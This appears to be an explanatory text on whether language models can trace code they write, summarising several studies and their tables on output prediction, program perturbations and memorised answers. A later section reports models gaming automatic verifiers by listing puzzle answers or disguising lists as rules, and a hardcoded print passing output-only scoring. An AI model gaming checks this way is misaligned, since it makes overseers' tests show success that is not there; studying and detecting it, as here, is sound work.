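A model may write correct code without being able to work out what it does to a particular input. Gao, Peng and Ren (2025), in *ReMind*, tested this on programs that the models had written themselves. They used problems from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench and kept only those for which every model's code passed all the tests. Each model then had to predict its own program's outputs without running it. The table gives the share of programs for which a model predicted every output correctly:

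| Model | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% | 42.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.5% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 57.3% |
| o1, low reasoning effort | 96.1% | 61.6% |
| o1, high reasoning effort | 97.4% | 64.0% |

In one case, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a correct function to count the numbers above 10 whose first and last digits are both odd. Given the list 71, −2, −33, 75, 21, 19, the function returns 3, for 71, 75 and 19. DeepSeek-V3 predicted 4 because it treated −33 as if it were 33, although its code correctly excludes −33.

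The scoring makes failures look more common than they are. Programs from LiveCodeBench had about 15 test inputs each, and one wrong prediction failed the whole program. If mistakes were independent, o1's score of 64.0% would mean it predicted about 97% of individual outputs correctly. Mistakes probably cluster in the harder programs, so the true figure is likely lower.

The models were also better at tracing their own code than code by other models that did the same job. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5% on its own HumanEval programs, but between 48.7% and 55.3% on the other models' programs. When it rewrote those programs before tracing them, its average on them rose from 52.6% to 57.9%. Style and familiarity evidently affect how well a model follows a program, although rewriting closed only a small part of the gap.

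Gao and colleagues reduced the errors further by having the model trace several versions of a program and then check the traces against the branches the program can take. This raised DeepSeek-V3's score on its own LiveCodeBench programs from 48.8% to 70.1%. Many of the original failures were apparently slips the model could correct with more checking.

A model that replies with `s[::-1]` might still fail to reverse a 64-character hash itself. That failure would not mean it misunderstands reversal, since experienced programmers also make mistakes when tracing their own code by hand. The results come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones trace programs much better, as GPT-5.2 did in the study by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska.

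### Changing the program

Another way to test whether a model follows code is to change the program slightly and see whether the model's prediction changes too. Python's `"lantern"[::-1]` returns "nretnal", but `"lantern"[::-2]` takes every second letter, starting from the end, and returns "nenl". A model that relies on the familiar expression and ignores the step size might give "nretnal" for both.

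In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) tested ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025. They made one small change to each program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and kept the change only if it altered the output. Some programs were common list functions, such as sorting and searching, which the models had probably seen many times. Others were random combinations of list operations that were unlikely to appear in training data.

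| Model | Common functions, original | Common functions, changed | Old answer given for changed function | Random programs, original | Random programs, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 98.2% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% |

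DeepSeek-Coder gave the original program's answer for more than half of the changed common functions. Changing the random programs, which act as a control, made almost no difference to accuracy, so the changes did not make programs harder to trace in general. DeepSeek-Coder seems to have matched the common functions to their familiar versions and given the usual answers. The two reasoning models in the table almost never gave the original program's answer.

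The reasoning models could still recognise the familiar version of a function, although they did not depend on it for the answer. When Yang and colleagues showed them both versions of a common function and asked which one they were more confident about, the models chose the original at least 95% of the time. With the random programs, they chose the original about half the time.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska made the opposite kind of change, rewriting programs without changing their output. Renaming the variables had a similar effect on CRUXEval as on LiveCodeBench, though the drop for Gemini 3 was smaller. GPT-5.2 was almost unchanged, at 87.0% compared with 86.0%, while Gemini 3 fell from 76.8% to 66.2%. These figures may understate the harm, because the models had extra chances to be right on up to two renamed versions of each program.

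The two kinds of change detect different faults. A model that has memorised a program's answer can still be right after a rewrite that keeps the output the same, but it will fail if the output changes. A model that relies on helpful variable names may do well until a rewrite removes them.

Designers can apply the same idea to model-written code by making small changes to the request. If "remove the spaces from both ends" becomes "remove the spaces from the left end", the model should switch from `strip` to `lstrip`. If it writes `strip` both times, it is probably responding to the general topic rather than the details.

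### Listing the cases instead of stating the rule

A program can also pass because it contains the answers. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a version of this in logic puzzles. Models were given descriptions of trains, some going east and some west, and had to find a general rule, such as "trains with a red car go east". An automatic checker accepted anything that sorted the given trains correctly. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule, and others hid such a list inside something that looked like a rule.

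Helff and colleagues exposed these answers by renaming the trains and running the checker again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not. The behaviour appeared in models that developers had trained with rewards from automatic checkers, and it was more common on harder puzzles. A model that the researchers trained with the original checker learned to take the shortcut, but an otherwise identical model trained with a checker that renamed the trains did not. These results come from one set of puzzles, so they do not establish how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

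A model asked to reverse "lantern" may write the program `print("nretnal")`. The model has reversed the word itself, and the program contains no procedure for reversing anything. If the model reversed the word correctly, the output is the same as that of `print("lantern"[::-1])`, so a scorer that checks only the output cannot distinguish the two programs. A hardcoded answer fails if the benchmark designer requires a function that takes the string as its input and runs it on a second string.

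### What fresh strings can establish

Code that gives the right answers on many new and varied strings is strong evidence of a correct procedure. If a function gives the right answer on all of 300 random strings, its failure rate on strings of that kind is very probably below 1%. Random strings may miss rare cases, so the designer should add strings that are likely to cause trouble, such as an empty string, a string of spaces or one with repeated letters.

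Code also has an advantage over the reasoning a model writes before a bare answer, because a program's steps actually produce its output when it runs. Anyone can read those steps or test them again.

Correct code does not show how the model came to write it. The expression `[::-1]`, which reverses a string, appears in many Python tutorials, so a model can recall it without working anything out. But tutorials are unlikely to contain a program that reverses every third word while keeping the capital letters in their original positions. If a model writes one that works on new strings, it has probably built it from simpler operations.
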